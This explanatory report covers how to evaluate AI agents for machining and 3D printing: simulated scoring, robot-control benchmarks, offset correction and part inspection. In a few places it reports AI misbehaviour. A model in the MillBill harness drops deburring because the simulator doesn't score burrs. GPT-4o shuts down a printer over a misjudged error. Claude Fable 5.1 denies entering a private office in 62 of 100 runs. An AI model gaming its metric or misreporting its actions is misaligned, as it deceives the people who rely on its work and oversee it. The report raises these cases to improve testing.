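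The harness starts by recognising features. A neural network treats the CAD model as a graph, with faces as nodes and shared edges as links, and labels each face as part of a hole, pocket, slot or other feature. Ordinary geometry code then measures each feature. On the bearing block, the harness should find three holes, with diameters of 22, 5 and 5 mm. If the user supplies drawing notes, the harness matches them to features, mainly by dimension. Given the note "22 H7", for example, it would plan to ream or bore the 22 mm hole after drilling.

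Next come the setups. The harness considers six directions from which a cutter could approach, one for each side of a box. It isn't enough for a surface to be visible from above, because a cutter has a limited length and sits in a holder that is much wider than itself. A cutter of usable length *L* can reach a point at height *z* only if

*H* − *z* ≤ *L*

where *H* is the highest point of the part underneath the holder. With MillBill's 40 mm holder and a 10 mm cutter, the holder sticks out 15 mm beyond the cutter on every side, so it can hit the rim of a deep pocket before the cutter gets to the floor. The harness chooses the direction that gives access to the most unwanted metal, then adds others for as long as they expose enough of what remains. This step matters a great deal. When the developers allowed only one setup, from above, the average score on their test fell from 97.4% to 66.4%.

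MillBill first uses the language model, Qwen3.8-27B, in the third step. For each setup, the harness drafts a plan from standard workshop practice. The model then looks up guidelines for the material and features, and revises the order of operations, the tools and the cutting speeds. MillBill takes this division of labour from Design-to-Plan. The model can choose only from a library of 75 cutters and never writes coordinates. The harness reduces any speed that exceeds the machine's limits.

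The harness then generates the toolpaths, partly with FreeCAD's machining tools and partly with its own code. If a path from its own code would cut into the finished part, the harness raises that section of the path clear of the part.

The harness simulates the cut by keeping a list of every cutter movement, from which it can calculate whether a cutter would have passed through any given point in the stock. It compares the result with the design and traces each error to a feature and to the last operation that cut there. The harness repairs some errors itself, for example by adding a finishing pass over leftover metal. For the others, the model picks from a short list of fixes, such as changing a cutter or cutting depth, or dropping certain operations. The harness keeps the best build.

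One part from the test shows both the value of this loop and a danger in it. After the first build, 92.5% of the surface was within tolerance, and the cutter had gouged almost all the rest. The model then removed the deburring operation, in which a tool runs along the edges to take off the ragged metal left by earlier cuts. In the second build, 99.9% of the surface was within tolerance and there were no gouges. But the simulation doesn't include burrs, so skipping deburring didn't lower the score. On a real part, someone would have to remove the burrs by hand.

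### The score and the results

MillBill's developers score a program by the share of the part's surface that ends up within a tolerance τ of the design, normally 0.1 mm. They scatter 600,000 points over the design's surface. At each point the script looks along a line perpendicular to the surface, at four distances up to τ on either side. If there is metal at all four distances outside the design, the point has excess material. If metal is missing at all four distances inside it, the cutter has gouged the part there. The score is

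Acc(τ) = Σ *aᵢgᵢ* / Σ *aᵢ*

where *aᵢ* is the area that point *i* represents, and *gᵢ* is 1 if the point has neither fault and 0 otherwise.

The test uses 100 parts in aluminium, steel, titanium and plastic, taken from GrabCAD, a website where engineers share CAD models. Ninety of them need more than one setup. For comparison, the developers gave the same parts to agents that wrote their own geometry and toolpath code.

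| System | Limits for each part | Feedback from the simulator | Within 0.1 mm | Within 0.05 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 3 hours | up to 3 builds | 97.4% | 89.3% |
| MillBill without a language model | not stated | repairs by the harness only | 97.0% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, own code | $2 and 80 turns | none | 94.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, own code | $2 and 80 turns | none | 83.0% | 78.9% |
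| Qwen3.8-27B, own code | 4 hours and 160 calls | 2 rounds | 7.9% | not reported |

The second row shows how little the language model adds to the harness. The model improved 43 of the parts and made 23 worse. The average gain is probably real but tiny (95% confidence interval: 0.09 to 0.68 points). Anyone who tests a model inside a powerful harness should also run the harness alone, or they may credit the model with the harness's work.

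The last row supports the same conclusion. With its own code, Qwen3.8-27B produced usable programs for only 82 parts. On those parts, 10.6% of the surface was already within tolerance before cutting, and on average the agent's cutting reduced that share.

GPT-6 Astra had a harder task than MillBill because it never saw the results of the simulator that graded it, though it could run Python and so could have written its own simulator. This accounts for part of the gap but perhaps not all of it, since MillBill scored 95.6% with a single build. The developers ran each system once per part. GPT-6 Astra's average also excludes one part on which the scoring failed, and counting that part as zero would lower the average to 93.4%.

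The results for individual parts show a large difference between the systems that the averages don't show. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on 29 parts, Opus 5.5 on 14, and MillBill on one. But GPT-6 Astra also scored below 90% on 18 parts, including one at 1.1%, while MillBill did so on five. If a simulation catches the worst programs before they reach the machine, a workshop might well prefer GPT-6 Astra, which is often exactly right and sometimes badly wrong, to MillBill, which is usually slightly wrong.

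This pattern may also explain why the ranking reverses at 0.05 mm, where GPT-6 Astra is slightly ahead. MillBill calculates many of its paths on a grid with cells at least 0.1 mm wide, so small deviations are likely. But MillBill wrote its programs for a 0.1 mm tolerance, and the developers rescored the same programs at 0.05 mm. It might do better if given 0.05 mm as its target.

### The bearing block under this metric

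The bearing block has a surface area of 9,972 square millimetres, and the wall of one bolt hole makes up 314 of them. A program that left out this hole but cut everything else perfectly would score 96.8%. A program that left out only the bore would score 86.1%, which is higher than Opus 5.5's average over the 100 parts.

The score is even less sensitive to the size of the bore. A point on the wall counts as faulty only if the surface is at least 0.1 mm out of place, so any diameter between about 21.8 and 22.2 mm would pass. This 0.4 mm range is about nineteen times as wide as the drawing allows.

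Reducing τ would not solve the problem, because τ allows equal deviation in both directions, while the bore may be up to 0.021 mm larger than 22 mm but no smaller. With τ set to 0.0105 mm, diameters from 21.979 to 22.021 mm would pass, and the lower half of that range is too small for the bearing. The simulator also replaces curved movements with short straight ones that can stray from the true curve by 0.01 mm, which is nearly all the variation the drawing permits on the radius.

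For a part like this, it would be better to check each feature against its own limits. The script can calculate the final bore diameter the program should produce, using the cutter's movements or the reamer's size, and compare it with the permitted range. If the diameter is 22.010 mm, the agent has understood the tolerance and aimed for the middle of it. The tester can do the same for the bolt holes and their positions, and fail the whole program if any of them is wrong. MillBill's surface score would still be useful for finding gouges in places nobody thought to check.

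Excess metal and gouges also deserve separate scores. The formula treats them alike, although another pass can correct only the excess. MillBill's developers report the two separately. Gouges covered 0.5% of the surface with MillBill, 1.5% with GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% with Opus 5.5.

### What the simulation leaves out

Because the simulation has no clamps, a program can get a perfect score and still cause a collision on a real machine. A program that trimmed the sides of the bearing block to their full 20 mm depth would drive the cutter into the jaws of a real vice. MillBill doesn't check for collisions with fixtures, and its test for the tool holder can accept positions where the holder would hit the part. It also doesn't check the machine's travel limits. Six of the 100 parts are too long for a typical machining centre, the longest at 1,840 mm, and MillBill averaged 98.8% on them.

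MillBill plans threads, but the simulator also leaves out the tools that cut them. This doesn't affect the bearing block, whose bolt holes are plain. If the holes were threaded, a program that cut the wrong thread would score the same as one that cut the right thread.

Cutter bending, one of the cutting effects that the simulation ignores, can be enough on its own to spoil the bore. A sideways force of 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg, bends the tip of a 10 mm steel cutter that sticks out 40 mm from its holder by roughly 0.01 mm, treating the cutter as a plain rod. If the cutter bends away from the wall all the way round, the bore comes out 0.02 mm too small, which uses up the whole tolerance. A machinist would expect this and take a light final cut or measure and adjust, but an agent has no reason to do either in a simulation that treats the cutter as rigid.

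Collisions are the easiest of these omissions to put right, because they are a matter of geometry. Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, proposes to prove that a program is free of them. The software sweeps the shape of the tool along its path and thickens the result by a safety margin, for example 2 mm, to allow for bending and other small errors. It divides this volume into small cells and checks that none of them belongs to a clamp or another obstacle:

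(path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin) ∩ obstacles = ∅

The symbol ⊕ stands for the sweeping and thickening, and ∅ means the two sets of cells share no cells. If the proof fails, the language model receives the faulty line of G-code, the coordinates of a box around the collision, and an instruction to go around it. This is much more useful to the model than a report that only says a crash occurred.

Lee's system is still a proposal and has yet to undergo full experimental tests. Even a successful proof would cover only collisions, so a program that cuts nothing would pass. The proof also depends on the vice being where the file places it. If someone moves the vice 10 mm without updating the file, a proven program can still hit it.

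Some information of this kind appears on the machine's screen. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) describes a model that reads a lathe program together with a picture of the controller's display. The model found more errors on the display, and more mismatches between the display and the program, when given a few worked examples. Its developers intended it for training people to write G-code by hand.

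### Checking files for 3D printers

3D printers also run on G-code, but people seldom write it by hand. A program called a slicer divides the CAD model into layers and generates the movements. Many mistakes are therefore in the settings, such as the nozzle's temperature or speed, and the published tests mostly measure whether an AI model can find them.

The best known is FDM-Bench, by Eslaminia and colleagues. FDM stands for fused deposition modelling, the common kind of 3D printing in which a hot nozzle lays down melted plastic. Models must recognise faults in G-code samples that represent different print defects, and answer questions from users with varying expertise. The original test covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, according to *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025). *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large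 Language Models* (2025) reports that the closed models were generally better at finding faults, while the larger Llama did as well or better on the questions. All four models are now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

Newer work keeps the same task. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) includes print-defect prediction in a wider benchmark that also has 127 general knowledge questions and several image tasks. *LLM-ADAM* (2026) divides the search for faults among three language models. One extracts the settings from the G-code, another extracts the recommended ranges from the printer and material documents, and the third compares them. This seems sensible, since it is easier to see that a temperature is outside its range than to find the problem in thousands of lines of movement commands.

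Finding a fault in someone else's file is easier than writing a good file, but the skill helps an agent that has to correct its own work. A similar test would be useful for milling. A tester would plant one fault in a correct program for the bearing block, such as a tool length that is wrong by 2 mm or a bore programmed to 21.9 mm. The agent would pass if it found the fault before the machine started. It should also get some correct programs, so that it can't pass by reporting a fault in every program.

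## Grading work at the machine

A correct program for the bearing block can still produce scrap if somebody loads the wrong piece of metal, puts it in the wrong place, or fails to keep the cut under control. Without a robot, an agent can do only some of the work at the machine.

### What remains once the program is correct

For each of the eight remaining jobs, the table gives the automation that workshops commonly use, the part people usually still do, and the result of a failure.

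| Job | Common automation | What a person usually does | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the stock | Robot arm or pallet changer | Fills the tray, loads one-off parts | Wrong alloy, or too little metal at an edge |
| Clamping | Hydraulic or pneumatic vice | Cleans the jaws, chooses the force | Block slips, tilts or bends |
| Setting the zero point | Touch probe in the spindle | Chooses which surfaces to probe | All features are off by the same distance |
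| Checking tools | Laser or contact sensor | Puts cutters in their holders | One tool's cuts have the wrong depth or width |
| Starting the cut | Signal from a cell controller | Runs the first part slowly, near the stop button | Crash within seconds |
| Noticing trouble | Limit on spindle load | Listens, looks at the chips | Rough surface or broken cutter |
| Removing chips | Coolant, air jets, conveyor | Pulls out long tangles | Jammed drill, scratches, tilted block |
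| Turning the part over | Robot with a stand for changing grip | Turns it by hand | Features on opposite sides don't line up |

Fixed automation can already do all eight for a part an engineer has prepared it for. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works* that most industrial robots follow scripted or remote-controlled routines, such as welding the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. So a tester learns little about the agent from a bearing block the cell has made before. A block with new dimensions is a better test because somebody has to choose new jaws, probing points and grips.

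Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A crash is loud, but a clamping error can be invisible until the block leaves the vice. A vice force of 10,000 newtons, which is ordinary for milling, presses on the block's two long sides and slightly squeezes the metal around the bore. A bore cut perfectly round in this state springs into an oval when the vice opens, about 0.01 mm longer in one direction than in the other (treating the block as a wide plate). That difference is half the tolerance, and a probe that measures the bore before the vice opens would miss it.

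Some checks can move into the machine itself. *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* (Johann, 2026) describes how the machine builder Chiron Group and the software company ModuleWorks are adding real-time collision avoidance to the machine's control. It also shows a camera that monitors the working area before machining. Such a camera might detect a vice that someone has moved without updating the file.

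An agent could also look at the control's screen, but an early test went badly. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* tested GPT-4.1, now an old model, on 16 pairs of lathe programs and screenshots, without cutting any metal. One light on the screen shows whether the lathe has gripped the workpiece. GPT-4.1 read it correctly in 11 of the 16 cases, and in only 5 after seeing worked examples, although the examples improved its reading of the other two lights. At best, it correctly judged whether the program and the screen agreed in 12 cases. Newer models would probably do better, but the harness could read the clamp signal directly from the controller instead.

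### Correcting the process while it runs

Sensors give indirect evidence of what is happening at the cutter. The load on the spindle motor rises when the cutter becomes blunt or cuts deeper than planned. A force sensor under the vice detects the same changes more precisely but costs more. Vibration sensors pick up chatter and chipped cutting edges. A camera can show the wear itself, but usually only while the machine is stopped, since coolant and chips block the view.

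The controller can respond by reducing the feed (the speed at which the cutter advances), which lowers the force because each tooth takes a thinner chip. It can also change the spindle speed, which can stop chatter, or change a tool offset, its record of a tool's size, to move the toolpath without rewriting the program. On a 3D printer, the main adjustments are temperature, speed and the flow of plastic.

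The right choice is of little use if it comes too late. Suppose a cutter with three teeth turns at 10,000 revolutions a minute and advances 25 mm a second, which is reasonable for aluminium. A tooth hits the metal every two milliseconds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests at Anthropic, reports that language models issue only 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, even without extended reasoning. At that rate, the cutter travels for at least 2.5 seconds between commands and covers at least 62 mm, more than the length of the block.

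The controller therefore needs an automatic limit that stops the machine when a tooth breaks or chatter suddenly starts. An agent can set that limit beforehand and work out afterwards why the machine stopped. It can also handle changes that take minutes or hours, such as a machine warming up or a cutter wearing down.

### One offset for a worn cutter

Suppose the workshop finishes the bore with a 10 mm milling cutter that circles inside it. The bore's diameter is

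*D* = 2(*p* + *r*)

where *p* is the radius of the circle that the cutter's centre follows and *r* is the cutter's real radius. With a new cutter, *r* is 5.000 mm. The controller sets *p* to 6.005 mm, and the bore comes out at 22.010 mm, near the middle of the permitted range.

Twenty blocks later the bore measures 22.002 mm, which would still pass but is close to the lower limit. Solving for *r* gives 4.996 mm, so the cutter's radius has shrunk by 0.004 mm. The agent enters −0.004 mm as the wear offset, the controller widens the circle's radius to 6.009 mm, and the next bore should measure 22.010 mm again.

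There are two easy mistakes here. If the agent enters the offset with the wrong sign, the next bore will measure 21.994 mm and fail. If it enters the whole change in diameter, 0.008 mm, as a change in radius, the bore will measure 22.018 mm. That block passes inspection, so a tester who looked only at the part would never learn of the error. (Some controllers do store offsets as diameters, and the agent has to find out which kind it is using.)

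Correcting too often is also a mistake. Suppose the cutter isn't wearing at all, and the bores vary randomly around the middle of the range with a standard deviation *σ*. An agent that cancels the whole of each block's error *eₙ* before cutting the next one gets

error of next block = *eₙ₊₁* − *eₙ*

The variance of this difference is 2*σ*², so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2. If *σ* is 0.004 mm and the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.9% of the bores will be out of tolerance if the agent makes no corrections, and about 6% if it corrects after every block.

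A tester could check an agent's offset decisions cheaply, without a machine, by giving it several series of bore readings and asking for the next offset after each one. Some series would contain real wear, and others only random variation, in which case the agent should leave the offset alone.

### Language models that watch a machine

The most complete experiment, *LLM-3D Print* (Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani, 2024), connected GPT-4o to a consumer 3D printer with two cameras. The printer paused after each layer while the model checked the images for defects. If the model detected one, it retrieved the printer's settings and changed them.

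The researchers tested this on a wrench, a piece of raised text and two single-layer squares, one in stiff plastic and the other in flexible plastic. For the wrench and the text, they reduced the flow of plastic by 25% after the first layer. Prints made without the model had rough edges and gaps that got worse from layer to layer, while those made with it had cleaner edges and layers that stuck together better. Before layer 9 of the wrench, a researcher also disturbed the printer's vertical axis by hand, so that the cause wouldn't appear in the model's list of past commands. GPT-4o detected the wrong height at layer 10 and repeatedly tried to correct it.

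This is real closed-loop correction, but on very few prints, and the comparison relies on how they looked, with no report of whether the wrench would fit a nut. Plastic also oozed from the nozzle during the pauses, leaving strings that the model could reduce but not remove. In early trials the model sometimes misclassified a persistent error as a critical failure and shut the printer down, so the researchers removed the shutdown commands.

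Jadhav and colleagues also asked 14 engineers to find defects in the same multi-layer prints. GPT-4o agreed well with them on the main faults and raised fewer false alarms than they did as a group. But it often confused blobs with strings, which look alike but can need different corrections.

In metal cutting, language models have so far mostly given advice. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to sort recorded vibration signals into three stages of wear. It scored 98.4% on a public dataset (macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three stages equally). A language model then turned the network's output into a report that recommends whether to replace the tool. Experienced CNC engineers preferred these reports to ones from a simple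 template, but a better template achieved most of the same improvement. Three stages of wear would also be too coarse for the bearing block, where the agent has to know that the cutter has lost 0.004 mm.

Hoang and colleagues describe ChatCNC, which answers questions about live data from milling machines, such as the spindle load at a given moment. It got 93.3% of the more complex questions right and failed when its database lacked the necessary context. It might help a machinist find out when a cutter began having trouble cutting, but it doesn't act on the answer itself.

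### How far general models can control a robot

A person or robot has to load the block and turn it over. A robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects usually uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. In 2026, general-purpose models also became fairly good at controlling such robots, though their performance varied widely between tasks.

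In July, Berman and colleagues had several models control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models specified each movement themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, even though the simulator paused while they were thinking. When the best model could move a cursor over the gripper's camera image and ask what was at that point and how far away it was, its success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole scene hardly helped. A touch probe provides the same kind of information about a vice, so an agent in a workshop should probably get probe readings as well as pictures.

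In the same study, the models also supervised a VLA and could accept, change or replace its movements. On familiar tasks, every model did worse than the VLA alone, because the models overrode movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that the VLA always failed, the stronger models had some success. An agent could likewise disrupt a proven loading routine in a robot cell, so a tester should also run the routine without the agent.

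OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a benchmark of handling tasks in simulation and on real robots, ahead of specialised VLAs. Astra chose the gripper's exact positions itself, but paused for seconds at a time to plan the next movement. *VICTR* (2026) tested Astra on a two-arm robot. Astra planned one to three seconds of movement, waited for the robot to finish, and looked again before planning more.

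The pauses would be tolerable for loading a machine, because a block on a tray stays where it is. If a load takes 30 movements with a four-second pause before each, the pauses add two minutes. That is acceptable for a single bearing block, but over a thousand blocks it adds up to about 33 hours.

Precision is a bigger problem. In tests with a robot arm, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Taking a blank from a tray is like the first task, but seating it squarely in a vice is more like the second. Machining the block takes two setups, so at a success rate of one in ten, only about one block in a hundred would sit correctly both times. A fixture that guides the block into place would help a great deal, but it would be an engineer's work, so the tester should report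 it.

Other results are consistent with this. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes precision tasks in which an error in the arm's path can prevent an insertion, and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that Astra showed limits in precise control on the benchmark. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team combined Astra with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and reached 48% on a subset of RoboDojo. Astra scored 28.97 on a version of the benchmark for agents, and by mid-October a system from Manifold AI had overtaken it with 46.58 (雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*).

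The models that followed in November are much better. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. They had five practice runs per task and could keep the notes and code they wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. In the task closest to machine loading, fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, GPT-6.2 Astra seated the part fully in all ten runs. But all the models tested got a total of only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 runs.

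Saving the code an agent writes during practice could matter a lot in a workshop. Even if the agent is slow to work out how to load the first block, it can write a routine that the robot then repeats at full speed without waiting for the model.

The newest models still fail most of the hard tasks on real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot version of RoboDojo, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical handling on Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on real jobs such as making milk tea and coffee.

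Playground also calculates that if progress continued for a year at the rate seen since September, the best model would finish nine in ten of those hardest tasks, at about $12 each. Three months is a short time to extrapolate from, and the company sells robot evaluations. Still, it found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026 and a large jump in the next three months, so any figure for precise handling may be out of date within weeks.

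Specialised robots are ahead where the task stays the same. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs. In a separate experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. As of February, though, Rivière and Denain rated the general skill of inserting small, unfamiliar objects as having "significant limits in lab", mainly because nobody had shown that a robot trained on one key or earphone case could handle another.

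### Four measures for this step

None of these robot tests involved a milling machine, so they don't show whether an agent could run one. A direct test would record four things.

The first is unattended time. The clock should start when the last person steps away and stop when someone has to return, the machine stops, or it begins the first block that later fails inspection. Without that last condition, a cell that made bad blocks all night would get an excellent score. The tester should report separate times for new parts and for parts the cell has made before.

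The number of interventions per good part shows how much help the agent had. If a cell makes 20 blocks with 6 interventions and 15 of the blocks pass, it needed 0.4 interventions per good block. The rules have to list the permitted human jobs in advance. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a robot dog, the researcher only connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Approvals don't count as interventions if the rules assign them to a person, but the tester should count them separately, because a person who can refuse a command can prevent a crash.

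Measuring an agent's crash rate takes many runs because crashes should be rare. If an agent completes 30 runs without a crash, its true crash rate could still be almost 10% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean runs. Most of these runs can use blocks of machinable wax, which does much less damage in a collision. The tester should also record each time the collision avoidance system activates, because the machine would have crashed without it.

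The fourth measure is recovery from a planted fault. Some suitable faults for the bearing block are:

| Planted fault | Available evidence | Good recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mm chip under one long edge | Probe finds one side of the block higher | Unclamp, clean and clamp again |
| Vice 1 mm from its recorded position | Probe finds the block's edge in the wrong place | Correct the zero point |
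| Tool length wrong by 2 mm in the controller | Tool sensor disagrees with the record | Measure again and correct the record |
| Chipped edge on the finishing cutter | Vibration rises during the cut | Change the cutter before the last pass |
| Blank 2 mm too short | Probe misses the end of the block | Reject the blank |

An agent that corrects the fault and makes a good block should get full marks. One that stops safely and asks for help should get partial marks, and one that continues despite the fault should get none. Some runs should contain no fault, as with faults planted in a program.

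Recovery can greatly change a robot's results. *CARE* (2026) added a method for correcting failed movements to an existing VLA and tested it on four real two-arm tasks, with 100 trials each. Average success rose from 30.8% to 50.0%. A tester should therefore report both the agent's first-try success rate and its final success rate. Although gripping a blank again takes only a few seconds, a second try at cutting the bore may ruin the block.

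The agent's own account isn't a reliable source for any of these counts. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in scenarios designed to bring out failures. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The tester should count crashes, stops and changed offsets from the controller's log, and use a camera to record every time a person reaches into the machine.

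## Inspecting the finished part

A run without crashes or interventions can still produce a bad bore. The only way to find out is to measure the block, and no single instrument can check everything on its drawing.

### What each instrument can detect

The uncertainties in this table are rough figures for good equipment in a temperature-controlled room.

| Method | Uncertainty on the bore | Good for | Misses |
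|---|---|---|---|
| Caliper | 0.03 mm | Outer faces, bolt holes | Any error in the bore smaller than this |
| Plug gauge | Gives no reading | Quick check of the bore | How far the bore is from its limits |
| Bore micrometer | 0.004 mm | Bore diameter | Position and squareness |
| Coordinate measuring machine | 0.002 mm | Diameter, position, squareness | Anything between the points it touches |
| Optical scanner | 0.03 mm | Overall shape | Deep holes, shiny patches |
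| X-ray scanner | 0.01 mm | Pores and hidden channels | Fine detail in thick or dense metal |
| Roughness tester | Not applicable | Finish of the bore wall | Size and position |
| Alloy and hardness tests | Not applicable | Wrong or badly treated metal | Shape |

A plug gauge is a hard steel cylinder whose ends have different diameters. The "go" end, 22.000 mm across, has to slide into the bore, and the "no-go" end, 22.021 mm across, must not. The check takes seconds but doesn't measure the bore's diameter, so an agent can't calculate a tool offset from it. The check can also miss an oval bore. If the diameter is 22.012 mm in one direction and 22.022 mm in the other, the bore is too wide in the second direction, but the narrower first direction still keeps the no-go end out.

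A coordinate measuring machine (CMM) touches the part with a small ball on a stylus and records the position of each contact. Software then fits circles and planes to the points. Measuring one circle near the top of a bore and another near the bottom can show whether the bore leans.

If the program touches that same oval bore at three evenly spaced points, the software fits a perfect circle with a diameter of 22.017 mm, because any three points that aren't in a line lie on a circle. Touching the bore at eight points would show that it isn't round.

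An X-ray scanner takes hundreds of images while the part turns and combines them into a three-dimensional picture that includes the inside. This is very useful for 3D-printed metal, which can contain pores, but less useful for a block cut from solid bar.

Some faults don't change a part's dimensions. The common aluminium alloy 6061 yields at about 275 MPa after heat treatment but at only about 55 MPa when soft. Both versions contain the same elements, so an alloy test can't distinguish them, but a hardness test can. A rough bore wall can also cause problems, because its peaks can flatten when the bearing goes in and leave the fit looser than expected from the measured diameter.

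### Readings close to a limit

Suppose an inspector measures the bore with a micrometer whose uncertainty is 0.004 mm and gets a reading of 22.019 mm. The reading is within tolerance, but the true diameter could be anywhere from 22.015 to 22.023 mm, and the top of that range is too large.

ISO (2017), the international standards body, gives rules for such cases in ISO 14253-1. The basic idea is that uncertainty counts against whoever is making the claim. A seller who wants to prove that the block is good has to stay clear of both limits by a margin called a guard band. Morehouse Instrument Company's *Decision Rules & Statements of Conformity* (2026) defines it as the interval between a tolerance limit and the corresponding acceptance limit. If *L* and *H* are the tolerance limits and *w* is the guard band, a reading *x* proves conformity only if

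*L* + *w* ≤ *x* ≤ *H* − *w*

A buyer who wants to prove that the block is bad needs a reading beyond the limits by the same margin. With a guard band equal to the uncertainty, the bore's readings fall into five ranges:

| Reading | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Below 21.996 mm | Too small |
| 21.996 to 22.004 mm | Undecided |
| 22.004 to 22.017 mm | Good |
| 22.017 to 22.025 mm | Undecided |
| Above 22.025 mm | Too large |

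So a measurement of 22.019 mm isn't enough to tell whether the bore is within tolerance. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.002 mm, half the stated uncertainty, and all true diameters are treated as equally likely beforehand, there is roughly a 16% chance that the bore is too large. The measurement of 22.002 mm for the bore that the worn cutter produced earlier is also inconclusive, even though it's within the tolerance.

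In the earlier example of a cutter that isn't wearing, about 0.9% of the bores are out of tolerance. If the inspector accepts every reading within the tolerance, about 30% of the bad blocks get through. The guard band reduces that to less than 1%, but it also leaves about 15% of all blocks unconfirmed, and nearly all of those are good. A second measurement on a CMM with an uncertainty of 0.002 mm would settle many of these cases, because the lower uncertainty widens the acceptance range to between 22.002 and 22.019 mm.

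*LAB 48 Decision Rules* (2020), a British guide for laboratories, gives an example of another rule, under which the inspector accepts readings up to the limits if the instrument's uncertainty is below a set maximum. Quality Magazine notes that a maker of safety-critical parts may insist on a guard band, while a company that tests its products again later may not need one. Whoever tests an agent should choose the rule before the first cut, because a block that measures 22.019 mm passes under one rule and not under the other.

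### How a robot inspects a part

Measuring one block takes minutes, but preparing to measure a new design can take much longer. An engineer has to read the specification, decide what to measure, program the instrument, and check the program. Software can plan collision-free paths for a coordinate measuring machine from a CAD model, but someone usually has to tell it which features to measure.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) built FRAME, a system that does more of this preparation itself (*Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating*). One of its two robot arms has a gripper and a camera, and the other carries a laser scanner that measures surface height along a line.

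A language model reads the instruction and picks the matching entries from a structured specification. Ordinary code then expands these into a full list of measurements. For the bearing block, "check that it's ready for its bearing" might expand into measurements of the bore's diameter, roundness and squareness. When the researchers left this expansion to the model, it usually identified the right faces and features but omitted individual measurements.

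Next, FRAME determines which way up the part is. The code lists every stable position the part could be lying in and predicts what the camera would show in each. It then chooses the smallest set of viewpoints that can distinguish them. One view from above is enough to tell whether our block is lying flat, because the bore is either visible or not. The front and back of the block look the same, so FRAME would need to distinguish them only if the drawing had different requirements for each.

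The language model scores how well each picture matches each face in the specification. The code combines these scores for each physically possible position and accepts the best position if its score is high and clearly above the second-best. Otherwise it accepts none.

When Qwen3-VL-8B named the faces directly, 45.2% of its answers were wrong on the simpler parts. With FRAME's checks, the system accepted a wrong answer in 2.4% of trials and refused to choose in 9.5%. On parts with altered shapes, the checks reduced wrong answers from 47.6% to 3.6%, but the system refused to choose in 19.0% of trials. Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, so a stronger one might do better without the checks.

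If the required face is hidden, a VLA turns the part over. In one test, it exposed the right face in only 15 of 40 attempts. A second look at the part kept the system from scanning the wrong face in 23 of the 25 failed attempts, and wrongly rejected only one of the 15 correct positions.

The laser can scan faster over a smaller height range. It can record 500 lines a second over its full range of 68 mm, and 8,000 over a range of 4.25 mm. With lines 0.025 mm apart, scanning our 60 mm block would take 4.8 seconds with the full range and 0.3 seconds with the narrow one, if the arm can move that fast. FRAME uses the narrowest range that still includes the feature with some margin.

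It then aligns the scan using the datums, the reference surfaces specified on the drawing. Aligning the scan by minimizing its average gap from the CAD model instead can give misleading results. Suppose both ends of the bearing block are 0.2 mm too far left, which the loose tolerances on the outer faces might well allow. The ends influence the fit more than the holes do, so a least-squares fit would shift the scan by about 0.12 mm, and the bore and bolt holes would all look out of place even though they are perfectly positioned relative to each other.

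FRAME identifies each hole by position, not size, so it can't measure a better hole nearby in place of a bad one. It fits a circle to the hole's edge and checks that the scan covered enough of that edge. If the scan is faulty, it scans again with different settings, but it keeps the result of a valid scan even if the hole is out of tolerance. The final report gives a verdict of pass, no pass or unresolved, and records which scan and surface each measurement came from.

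In physical tests on 3D-printed parts and a few machined ones, FRAME was faster and more reliable than a version that measured everything and a version in which the language model made all the decisions. It also accepted the fewest bad parts. But the tests used only one copy of each printed design, so they provide little evidence about variation between parts.

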